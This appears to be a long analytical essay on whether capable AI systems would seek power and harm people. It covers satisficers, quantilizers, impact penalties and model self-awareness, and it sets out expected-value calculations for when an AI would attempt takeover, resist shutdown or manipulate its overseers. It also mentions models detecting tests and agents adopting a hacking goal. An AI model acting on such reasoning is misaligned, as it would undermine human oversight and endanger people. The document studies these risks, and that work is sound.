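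An agent that reasons about its own code can get even a simple choice wrong. Suppose an agent wants only money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It first looks for a proof that taking the $5 would get it $5 and taking the $10 would get it nothing. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

If the agent found the proof, the proof's conclusion would be true. The agent would take the $5 and get $5, and in formal logic any statement about what happens if it takes the $10 counts as true if the agent doesn't take the $10. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that if we can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, we can prove the statement. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5. Adding uncertainty about the situation often doesn't solve the problem.

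A system can resist being unplugged without solving these problems. It only has to foresee that a certain event would stop it or change what it does. Similarly, people choose the more valuable banknote and look after their health with only a rough idea of how their brains work. The unsolved problems are a stronger objection to the prediction that a system will keep its goal through many rounds of redesign, since each version would have to work out what a more intelligent successor would do.

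### Danger without a self-model

A system can gather resources without a self-model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent does so from outside its universe, and AIXI may behave similarly. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes AIXI as eventually degenerating into "reward hijacking", or taking control of whatever supplies its rewards. AIXI models a world that includes the people who could cut off those rewards, so it could have a reason to stop them.

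If a system has no self-model, the thesis loses much of its case that the system would protect itself and preserve its goals, but its case for harm from side effects and from gathering resources still holds. Such a system would probably be easier to switch off, because it might not recognize that being switched off would affect its pursuit of its target.

A defender can also reply that a system will develop a self-model without anyone adding it. A system that learns to predict its surroundings should learn about the machine it runs on, which is part of those surroundings. This seems especially likely for language models, because people write a great deal about them, including how companies train and replace them.

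Wyeth and Hutter examine a formal version of this idea, in which an agent called "joint AIXI" predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. They prove that the predictor can fail to learn even a world that repeats each action back to it, if an adversary chooses the actions. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic world of the kind they study. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose actions that cause this failure. They think more highly of "reflective AIXI", which can consider worlds containing agents like itself. But it needs unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own design.

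### What language models know about themselves

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, tested 18 language models on 14,381 items covering what they call metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. On a 153-question version also given to 36 people, engineers averaged 66.7, PhD students 65.8 and high-school students 62.7, while the best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9. Most of the models did markedly worse than people on metacognition and self-awareness. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

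Much of the overall score has little to do with self-protection, since it includes items on cultural norms and other people's beliefs. Even some of the self-awareness items are of doubtful relevance, such as one in which the model must name its favorite ice cream flavor ten times and is rewarded for consistency. In a more relevant item, the model must say whether writing thoughtful replies or using its charm and beauty would be a more feasible way for it to persuade someone. On items like this, the models averaged only 62% above the level expected from guessing. In other items, the model must judge, for example, whether its answer would be used to evaluate it. This was the only tested ability on which the median model did better than people.

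*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarizes two findings from 2025 that also suggest models have some self-knowledge. Models that make high-risk decisions or write insecure code can describe these habits without being trained to do so. Models' judgments about whether a scenario is real also correlate strongly with people's, and testing jargon and unusually formal conversation are among the clues that a scenario is a test.

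*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates the evidence on situational awareness as conflicted. A model might recognize a public test because it memorized the test, or describe its own behavior by repeating a learned pattern. In a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, whose methods the review considers strong, models failed tests of situational awareness. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) also points out that the Situational Awareness Dataset, a widely used test, covers models' knowledge of facts about themselves but not their ability to simulate their own operation.

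Whether a model has memorized these facts or has some deeper access to itself matters less for self-protection than for the study of minds. A patient can learn from a textbook that her heart will fail without treatment, and act on it without feeling any symptoms. Similarly, a model that has only read that companies retrain and replace models like it has the information it would need to protect itself. It would still have to apply that information to itself when choosing what to do, and its answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence that it does. Predicting its own behavior matters more for goal preservation, because a realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, has to predict what a modified version of itself would do.

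## The assumption of open-ended actions and goals

An agent that can act on the world and knows that people can switch it off may still have no use for power. Suppose an AI office assistant has full use of a computer, and its only job is to book a table for four at seven tonight. It might be able to rent servers, copy itself and buy the restaurant, but it can book the table with a phone call.

For the drives to follow, an agent needs two more properties, and it can have either without the other. The first is an open-ended action space, which includes ways of gaining further actions. The second is an unbounded goal, which more resources, time or certainty would always help advance.

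| | Bounded goal | Unbounded goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions | A calculator doing one sum | An elevator controller that tries to carry as many passengers as possible, forever |
| Open-ended actions | The assistant booking a table | An agent with a computer that tries to make as much money as possible |

An elevator controller could carry more people with a second shaft, but it can only move the car and open the doors, and no sequence of those actions will build a shaft. A short list of actions doesn't always limit a system this much. A keyboard has about a hundred keys, but someone using one can write any program, and the program can send emails or hire people. We therefore have to ask what a system can do by combining its actions.

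A bounded goal weakens the drives by leaving less time for them to benefit the agent. The chess robot's rewrite took 100 games to produce a net gain, so a robot with only 50 games left would be worse off for making it. Extra money is useless to an agent that already has enough for its job, and staying switched on matters to it only until the job is done.

### What the paperclip maximizer builds in

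Carlsmith points out that the paperclip maximizer, the standard picture of a dangerous AI, has several features that intelligence alone doesn't give it. It values resources linearly, so twice as much metal is always worth twice as much to it. Its time horizon is unlimited, and it values a paperclip made in a billion years as much as one made today. It wants a single product, repeated over and over. It also values only outcomes, so it has no objection to lying or stealing as such.

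The first two features make the goal unbounded. Without linear value, the agent may get most of what it wants early on, and without the long horizon, it has less reason to build up resources. Caring about more than outcomes limits the means it will use. Wanting a single product affects how bleak the result looks to us more than it affects what the agent does. Carlsmith warns against taking comfort in variety, because the digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern, yet a universe full of them would still be worthless to people.

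He accepts that any story of AI takeover needs an agent that cares somewhat about outcomes and looks some way ahead. But an agent can do both and still differ a great deal from the paperclip maximizer.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one unbounded desire is enough to keep an AI from being satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, they give the example of a diver who needs oxygen and also wants to make the world better. A full tank meets the first desire, but the second has no limit, so the diver is still not satisfied overall. They expect an AI to have many complicated preferences, which makes it more likely that more resources would always help satisfy at least one of them.

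This is a good argument about resources the agent can take without giving anything up. It is much weaker when taking them is risky, because the agent must then weigh its unbounded desire against everything it could lose.

### Gambling for the last 1%

Carlsmith considers an AI that gets 99% of the value available to it from a very small amount of resources and needs the galaxies only for the last 1%. Suppose the full value is 1, and the AI gets 0 if it tries to seize everything and fails. It gets 0.99 if it leaves things as they are and 1 if it tries and succeeds, so trying has a higher expected value only if the chance of success is above 99%.

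More generally, let v be the value of leaving things as they are and f the value after a failed attempt. The attempt pays when:

chance of success > (v − f) ÷ (1 − f)

| Value without the attempt | Value after a failed attempt | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.000000001 | 0 | one in a billion |

The last row describes a paperclip maximizer that, if it stays peaceful, gets a billionth of what it could reach. If its value is linear, it should take almost any gamble. The AI in the first row also has an unsatisfied desire, but it should turn down a takeover with a 95% chance of success. The third row shows that an AI has much less reason to be cautious when the consequences of failure are light.

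People also affect the value of leaving things as they are. If the AI in the first row expects a 20% chance that its developers will shut it down anyway, and shutdown is worth 0 to it, the value of its peaceful option falls to about 0.79. It should then gamble if its chance of success is above about 79%.

None of this protects people from a system that is nearly certain to win. With a 99.9% chance of success, the first AI gains 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009 by trying. Even a slight aversion to harming people would outweigh this small gain, but an AI with no such aversion would go ahead.

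### Why a bounded task may not stay bounded

The usual reply to proposals for modest goals is that an agent can always make success more certain, as Bostrom's agent does when it keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick in Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if a cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. The goal is limited to one cauldron and a few hours, and the score cannot exceed 1.

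But the broomstick maximizes its expected score, and its probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Another bucket of water makes success very slightly more likely, so it keeps pouring and floods the workshop. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that only wants one car to be red could build defenses to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

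The reply is correct about a pure maximizer of the probability of success, but only while the agent can still affect the result. Such an agent doesn't value certainty for its own sake, so checking the cauldron helps only if the broomstick can add water when it finds too little. Once the one o'clock deadline has passed, it has no reason to check again. The car example is different because the car's color has no deadline.

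A time limit therefore ends the agent's pursuit of certainty at the deadline, but doesn't restrain it before then. A weak broomstick can do little in an hour except carry water, but a very capable one might do much more. The broomstick also doesn't care what happens after 1 p.m., so it has no reason to switch off any machines it has set running. And if it has to fill the cauldron every morning, it has a reason to make sure it still exists tomorrow.

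A penalty for each action, by contrast, can make the broomstick stop. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to the cauldron not being full, and each check, with a top-up if necessary, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.009 to its expected score, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If every check carries a penalty of 0.001, the broomstick makes one and stops. A small fixed penalty is enough here, provided it covers the things people care about. If the score penalizes only the use of the broomstick's own electricity, the broomstick can avoid the penalty by using someone else's.

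Discounting makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent earns a point a day, and each day's points count for 1% less than the previous day's. It could instead spend a year gathering resources and earning nothing. Points a year from now count for only about 2.6% as much as today's, so the year of gathering is worthwhile only if it multiplies the agent's daily earnings by more than 39. If the discount is 0.1% a day, an increase of about 44% is enough. Discounting can thus keep an agent from gathering resources if its earnings would grow slowly, but a system that could multiply its earnings a thousandfold within the year would gather them at either rate.

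### Satisficers

Designers could keep the goal and change how hard the agent pursues it. A satisficer accepts an option that is good enough and doesn't look for the best one. Arbital suggests that the broomstick could accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. It would then not have to keep searching for better plans that take more and more resources.

The threshold has to apply to a sensible score. One commenter on a 2011 post by Armstrong, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is content with an expected total of nine paperclips. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected total of ten, so the agent could accept that gamble even though it would almost certainly make none. If the score counts at most nine paperclips in any outcome, the gamble's expected score is almost zero.

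Armstrong argues that a satisficer that can rewrite itself may turn itself into a maximizer, because that is a simple way to reach its target. A reader gave an example in which Sally, a satisficer, needs an expected nine paperclips and is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. Sally knows she would take the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, which is too low. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will refuse the nine, and her expected total will be (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9.

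Other readers objected that Sally could choose her whole strategy in advance, though in this game that means acting as a maximizer would. They also pointed out, correctly, that a satisficer has no need to change if it already expects to reach its target. This makes the title of the post too strong, but such an agent has no reason to avoid changing either, because a satisficing rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan it will pick. Flooding the workshop has more than a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, and so does building a powerful maximizer to do it.

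In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a lazy person who sees a chance to create a tireless servant. They accept that developers could train an AI to avoid excessive effort, but they expect the effect to be superficial and to fail as the system becomes capable enough to cure cancer. Their main reason is that pushing towards an outcome is a simpler and more stable structure than pushing a little and then stopping. This is a prediction about what training produces, and the essay includes no experiment that tests it.

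The restraint would matter if it did last. *The Veto Variable* argues that people's ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to it under almost any goal, but concedes that an agent that stops optimizing at a threshold may never take that disadvantage into account.

### Penalties on impact

Another design subtracts points for changing the world. An AI that has to paint one car pink would earn a point for the car and lose points for its other effects, so a plan that converted a city into paint factories would score very low.

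Arbital's *Mild optimization* warns that an AI penalized for its impact would still try as hard as it could, but now to keep that impact close to zero. Suppose the penalty covers everything that would not have happened without the AI, and the AI paints a car pink. The owner's surprise then counts as an impact, so the AI has a reason to keep the owner away from the garage. A hard search is also likely to find any flaw in how designers measure impact.

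For this reason, Arbital recommends combining the penalty with a small goal and a system that doesn't optimize very hard, so that each can make up for flaws in the others. The penalty would also limit how much such a system could help people. Curing a common disease would change the world enormously, so a penalty strict enough to prevent a takeover might also prevent the cure.

### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents the quantilizer, a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that comes with a proof. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human might take in its place, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

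The proof puts an upper bound on hidden costs, which are harms that the score leaves out. D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and c(a) is the action's hidden cost, which is never negative.

1. The quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions, which together have probability q under D, and drops the rest.
2. The probabilities of the remaining actions add up to q, so it divides each of them by q to make them add up to 1.
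3. No action's probability is now higher than D(a) ÷ q.
4. Multiplying each probability by the action's cost and adding up the results gives:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

Suppose the trusted distribution describes a company's engineers, and one in a million of their actions would cause a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most 100 times as high, or one in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. The limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous.

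A maximizer has no comparable protection, because it always takes the highest-scoring action. If the engineers would take that action only once in a billion times, its hidden cost could be a billion times the average for their actions. By Yudkowsky's measure, picking from the top 1% takes about 6.6 bits of optimization. Each extra bit halves q, the fraction being picked from, and doubles the limit on the expected cost.

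*Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is probably fine, even if you can't vouch for any particular apple. The paper also asks how designers would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. If one in 100 of the engineers' actions would cause a disaster, the limit on the chance of disaster at q = 0.01 is 100%, so it gives no protection.

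Repeated decisions are a harder problem. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes ten choices. The engineers would make ten top-1% choices in a row only once in 10²⁰ attempts. If the harms from the choices add up, the total is still at most 100 times the engineers'. But if ten harmless steps can combine into something terrible, the guarantee for the whole sequence weakens from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10²⁰. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the harms are independent. Designers could have the quantilizer choose an entire plan at once, which restores the factor of 100 but limits the quantilizer to the best 1% of plans a human would come up with.

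*When to use quantilization* examines the assumption that hidden effects can only be harmful. If actions can also have large hidden benefits, the quantilizer may stop taking the most beneficial ones, because these don't necessarily score well. If hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution guarantees a limit on losses. The post concludes that quantilization suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a human is enough, and that experiments are needed to show whether any important task is like that.

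The choice of distribution also explains why this guarantee is compatible with the theorem that quantilizers tend to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli analyze a quantilizer that starts from a uniform distribution over outcomes, while Taylor's guarantee depends on starting from actions that are usually safe. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid building a maximizer as long as that is very unlikely under its distribution. This was easier to assume in 2015, but engineers now routinely hand work to AI agents, so a distribution based on human behavior would include doing that.

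Milder optimization can also be combined with a different target. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose AI that "softly" maximizes people's power to pursue a wide variety of goals. They suggest that this might be safer than giving an AI a utility function to maximize directly.

### Today's agents

Current AI agents largely meet the first half of the assumption, open-ended actions, because they can write programs, run them and use the internet. Their goals are usually bounded tasks, such as fixing a bug or summarizing a set of documents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes understanding such systems as pursuing goals with limited resources, so that keeping to a budget, referring a decision to a human supervisor and knowing when to stop are part of doing the job correctly.

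In a February 2026 post, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, Jemal Young argues that current models behave like satisficers. Developers train models to be helpful, which has no obvious end point, yet the models finish their tasks and stop. Unlike the broomstick, they don't seem to reason about reducing their uncertainty. Young also doubts that the drives themselves would create open-ended goals, since an agent has no reason to keep pursuing a means once it has achieved the end.

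One commenter replies that models stop mainly because they can't work well for longer, and that a more capable model with the same values would behave like a maximizer. The post doesn't settle this. Agents that can work for weeks would be a better test than agents that work for minutes. If they still stop when the job is done, that would be evidence against the commenter's claim.

Young thinks open-ended goals could come from training on open-ended tasks, or from rewards that accumulate with no end point. Young considers it very unlikely that a model trained on bounded tasks would develop an open-ended goal by itself, because the goal would have to outperform simpler habits and survive any penalty for wasted effort. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that a person who learned her world was a simulation would start to care about the computer running it, although nothing in her life had trained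 her to. On this view, values tend to extend to whatever an agent discovers it can affect. The example is persuasive about people, but it applies to a trained model only if the model's values extend in the same way.

Open-ended goals may not come only from training, since the same commenter expects people to ask capable systems to take open-ended action and make things go well for humanity. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes a small-scale precedent, in which researchers let models rewrite their own prompts. Two conditions had no defined endpoint. In one, the models had no assigned goal and could do whatever they liked, including nothing. In the other, they were asked to create a happier version of themselves and had to decide what "happier" meant.

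An agent may get its goal from another AI agent instead of a person. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), this happened in July 2026, when hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A developer who gives an agent a bounded task therefore can't assume that it will pursue only that task.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, suggests giving AI systems some of what they want when developers can easily provide it. For example, developers could reinforce the behavior of a system that wants reinforcement, as long as they don't rely on the resulting version for critical work. In the gamble for the last 1%, this makes leaving things as they are more valuable to the AI. Redwood Research acknowledges that satisfied systems might try less hard or turn to more ambitious goals. It also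 warns that the method stops working once AI is vastly more powerful than humanity. At that point, a takeover would be nearly certain to succeed, so even a very small gain could make it worthwhile.

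## From acquiring resources to harming people

A system can acquire resources without harming anyone. A company that needs copper can buy it or look for a deposit that nobody owns. So the argument needs a reason why a strong optimizer would get resources in ways that harm people, when most of the matter and energy it could reach is far from us.

### Three routes to harm

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. His first reason for expecting it to kill us is that living things contain usable energy. He recalls, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square meter of sunlight supplies in a day. Space contains far more energy than Earth, but Soares points out that the AI can take both, as long as it gets more energy from the biosphere than it spends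 collecting it. The AI might also surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors, and Earth would freeze.

By his figure, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun emits that much in all directions in about 0.4 milliseconds. An agent that wants as much energy as possible would still gain from burning all life, but only a tiny amount.

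Soares's other reason is that people could interfere. A civilization that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this. A commenter replies that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with what the people need.

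People could also die as a side effect of a large project, without the AI gaining anything from their deaths. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares, thinks pollution from very rapid industrialization is a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

Greater strength could make some of the three routes more likely and others less likely. People pose the greatest threat to a weak AI, and Christiano thinks that killing them might be its easiest way to win a conflict. A very powerful AI could protect itself using almost none of its resources, but it could also carry out projects large enough to ruin the planet.

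Yudkowsky and Soares use all three routes in their 2025 book and its online supplement. In the supplement's page *Instrumental Convergence*, they imagine a new superintelligence with perhaps millions of strange preferences, none of them best satisfied by happy, free people. It would not want to share the universe with a rival, so it would have a reason to stop humanity from building one. They call this urgent because the AI doesn't control the deadline, and think the urgency might force a young AI to act too early. The AI would also prefer plans that work quickly and leave few decisions to others, because these are more reliable. Several superintelligences that had agreed to divide everything among themselves would also have a reason to keep out new rivals.

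They say this holds for "almost any goal" rather than every goal, because an AI could in principle care deeply about people. Their case therefore depends on two further claims, which *Resources for Chapter 5* lists as central points: people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little.

Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes, and is more explicit about his assumptions. He assumes that developers train AI by trial and error, keep pushing it to be more ambitious, and take no specific measures against the problem. He expects disaster if the resulting systems are powerful enough to defeat humanity and have ambitious, unintended aims.

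### How far each argument gets

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- *Goal realization*: certain means, such as power, would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

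Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he works for a salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. So an agent might not pursue something that would be useful to it, or might pursue it without doing much harm.

The table shows the strongest of these claims that each argument supports, and under what conditions.

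| Argument | Strongest claim it supports | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's list | Goal realization | Many goals and situations |
| *The Veto Variable* | Goal realization | The agent sees human intervention only as a loss |
| Omohundro's chess robot | Goal pursuit | One unbounded goal and nothing else of value |
| Turner and colleagues' theorems | Goal pursuit | Optimal agents, most reward functions and suitable symmetries |
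| Tarsney's results | Goal pursuit | One position clearly offers more power than another |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model | Catastrophic goal pursuit | The agent cares too little about the region where people live, and taking its resources pays |

Bensinger's argument about plans doesn't fit in the table, because it concerns what most successful plans would do, not what agents will choose. Harm from neglected variables doesn't fit either, because a factory can poison the air without its owners seeking power over anyone.

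People often argue from the second claim to the third by saying that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that a slight misalignment isn't enough. An AI that valued green tea a little too much would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow anyone. To disempower people, an AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of doing so, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed that harm. For example, an AI might count disempowering humanity as a loss of a million points and each paperclip as a gain of one. It would then favor a takeover that let it make ten million extra paperclips.

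Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. One system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for raising the top of the red brick, so it learned to stand that brick on its end. Another, trained to open chests with keys, also learned to collect keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys around. Thorstad thinks that language models understand people too well to make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. He took an example from Russell and asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer sooner. It refused on moral grounds.

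This is weak evidence, because a system can know what people want and still pursue something else. Karnofsky points out that human judges sometimes reward a wrong answer because they believe it. Training then favors saying what the judge will believe over telling the truth, and a system needs to understand people well to predict what a judge will believe. But Thorstad is right that an argument for catastrophe has to show how large the errors will be.

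### The cost of human intervention

Aaron Kingsley Clark's *The Veto Variable* looks for a source of conflict that doesn't depend on how wrong the AI's goal is. It extends the chess robot's reason for guarding its plug to anything people might do to stop or change an AI:

expected result = result without intervention − (chance of intervention × average loss if it happens)

Suppose an AI would score 1,000 points if left alone, but there is a 20% chance that people will intervene and lower its score by 500. Its expected score is 1,000 − 0.2 × 500 = 900. Other things being equal, its expected score would be higher if people were less likely to intervene, whether it earns points for making paperclips or computing digits of pi.

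The AI's goal must take time to achieve and must not itself require human welfare. The AI must also see no benefit in being corrected. An AI that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes might gain more from oversight than it loses, even if it is certain about its goal.

Clark compares four responses: accepting the risk, becoming indispensable, influencing the people in charge, and removing them. People also supply the AI with electricity, hardware and repairs. If it would lose 300 points without these, removing people would leave it with 700. That is worse than the 900 it could expect by leaving them in place, even if the attempt used no resources and were certain to work. If a more capable AI would lose only 20 points, removal would leave it with 980. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, trying raises its expected score when the chance of success is above 900 ÷ 980, or about 92%.

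Human defenses can therefore make removal a bad choice for the AI, but this deterrent weakens as the AI becomes less dependent on us and more confident of winning. The comparison also covers only a single decision, whereas an AI could first use influence to weaken the defenses and then reconsider removal.

Clark concedes that knowing the direction of a pressure but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Employees and companies face similar choices and almost never try to destroy the authorities that can overrule them. But companies do lobby, hide information and try to become too big to fail. If AI systems behaved the same way, quiet influence would be a greater concern than violent takeover.

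Even a benevolent goal might not prevent this. An AI whose goal is for people to flourish can't advance it by killing them, but it might by manipulating its overseers. Clark guesses that AI laboratories and their regulators employ about 20,000 people, or 2.5 millionths of humanity. If manipulation harms only them, an AI that adds up everyone's welfare would count it as a very small loss. The loss would be much larger if the AI also counted everyone else as harmed by losing control over how they are governed.

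### What it would cost to spare us

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky works out what an AI with a Dyson sphere would lose by leaving a gap for Earth. The table compares this with two other ways of sparing people.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Sunlight for the whole Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
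| 100 watts each for eight billion people | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| A month's delay, if it could use its resources for ten billion years | about 8 × 10⁻¹² of that time |

Yudkowsky compares the gap in the sphere to asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but that doesn't mean he will. His money would run out after about two billion such gifts, and he could spend it on far more than two billion things.

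Christiano estimates that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would pay much more than that for various odd purposes, such as helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, so he doesn't see how anyone can be confident it wouldn't care about us at all.

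The two sides mostly agree on the arithmetic. An AI that gives no weight to human survival will take the sunlight, however little it gains. If it values our survival at a millionth of the Sun's output, that is about 2,200 times the value of the sunlight it gives up by leaving the gap. But a slight dislike of people would outweigh that sunlight just as easily. Whether the AI spares us therefore depends much more on what it wants than on how much energy we use.

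Two equally strong AIs could have goals that differ by only one part in a million, yet because of that difference one would kill everyone and the other would not. This is a problem for the claim that the target hardly matters.

Christiano still thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He thinks the most likely cause is war between AI systems, because a lead of a few days could decide which one gets most of the resources. A weak AI might also kill people while taking over, or carry out threats meant to make them surrender. Another AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a data center. An AI might also be very impatient. If it discounted the future by 1% a day, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything that comes after it by about 26%, rather than by a trillionth. He considers it less likely that an AI would kill us simply because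 it didn't care.

Soares answers that his post was only about complete indifference. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he expects it to replace us with an edited version, which he counts as killing us. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to conservationists, who might remove agonizing parasites from nature if they could. An AI that cared a little about people getting what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

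These examples are a good reason not to expect a pleasant life from an AI that cares about us slightly, but they don't show that it would probably kill us, since some ways of caring would leave us alive and others wouldn't. In the same discussion, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt very roughly estimated that if a misaligned AI takes over, there is a 40% chance that more than half of all people die and a 20% chance that more than 99% do.

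### Trade instead of seizure

An AI might also spare people because it could trade with them. Under the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each need 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours for 10 hotdogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
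|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 15 hotdogs and 60 buns, and exchanges 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Both countries save time. But the example compares trade only with no trade, and Freedonia might do even better by taking Sylvania's land. When cars replaced horses, the work of many horses was no longer worth the cost of their hay. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that nobody has to pay for goods they can take.

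Matthew Barnett, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more optimistic. He argues that AIs with legal rights could pursue even unwelcome goals by getting jobs and buying property, and that people would benefit from trading with them. Like Omohundro's proposal to restrain machines with laws, his argument depends on the law being enforceable against the AI.

### Grace's objections

Grace doubts that goals learned from people would be far enough from ours to cause a disaster. People's values differ, and one person might reach different values by reflecting at different times. A range of values is therefore safe enough, and an AI's values only have to fall within it. She compares Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom to a face without a nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but AI systems trained on photographs almost never do.

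Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% good. Its good behavior in training might depend on having a much narrower set of options than it would have later. Producing a typical face is also different from searching for the face that gets the highest possible score, as in Carlsmith's comparison with cats. Grace's evidence is about typical faces, so it is more reassuring about systems that imitate people than about strong optimizers.

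She also questions how much power intelligence brings. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the world. Most of that difference comes from knowledge and cooperation accumulated over generations. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, working on it. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and even a superintelligence probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than we can.

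These are good reasons to doubt that one AI slightly smarter than a person could take over the world, but weaker reasons to doubt that large numbers of AIs working together could. Grace expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, and she thinks that systems with the combined ability of a million human civilizations probably could take over. Her objection is therefore mostly about how strong AI systems would have to be to do so.

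Grace, like Gallow, points out that something useful isn't always worth pursuing. Ruling the universe might help her find romance, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. An AI might find it much easier, but the argument works only if it is so much easier that a laughable plan becomes the best one available. She adds that the usual case for catastrophe applies almost word for word to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from ours, seek power and can do things no individual can. They cause real harm, but people have mostly kept them under control.

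A defender can answer that corporations are made of people, who need air and food and can refuse orders. Grace replies that the argument should then include those differences among its premises. Clark's comparison includes one of them. A company that destroyed the society around it would lose its workers, customers and suppliers. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories would have much less to lose.

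## What the thesis predicts and what would refute it

A defender of the thesis can explain why chess engines and corporations haven't destroyed us by pointing to something each of them lacks. These explanations may be right, but if every harmless system turns out to lack something, it is unclear what could count against the thesis. It helps to compare three hypotheses about where the danger comes from:

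- *The strength hypothesis*: danger grows with optimization strength for nearly any target.
- *The conditions hypothesis*: danger grows with strength only in systems that have access to the world, a self-model, and open-ended actions and goals.
- *The motives hypothesis*: danger depends mainly on what a system has learned to want and to avoid.

All three imply that a strong system with bad motives and wide access is dangerous. They differ over what happens when only one factor changes.

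| Hypothesis | Change only the target | Change only the strength | Change only the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Danger stays about the same | Danger rises, even with narrow access | Limits delay a strong system but don't stop it |
| Conditions | Danger stays about the same while the goal is unbounded | Danger rises if all the conditions hold, and otherwise stays low | Danger rises sharply with wider access if the other conditions hold |
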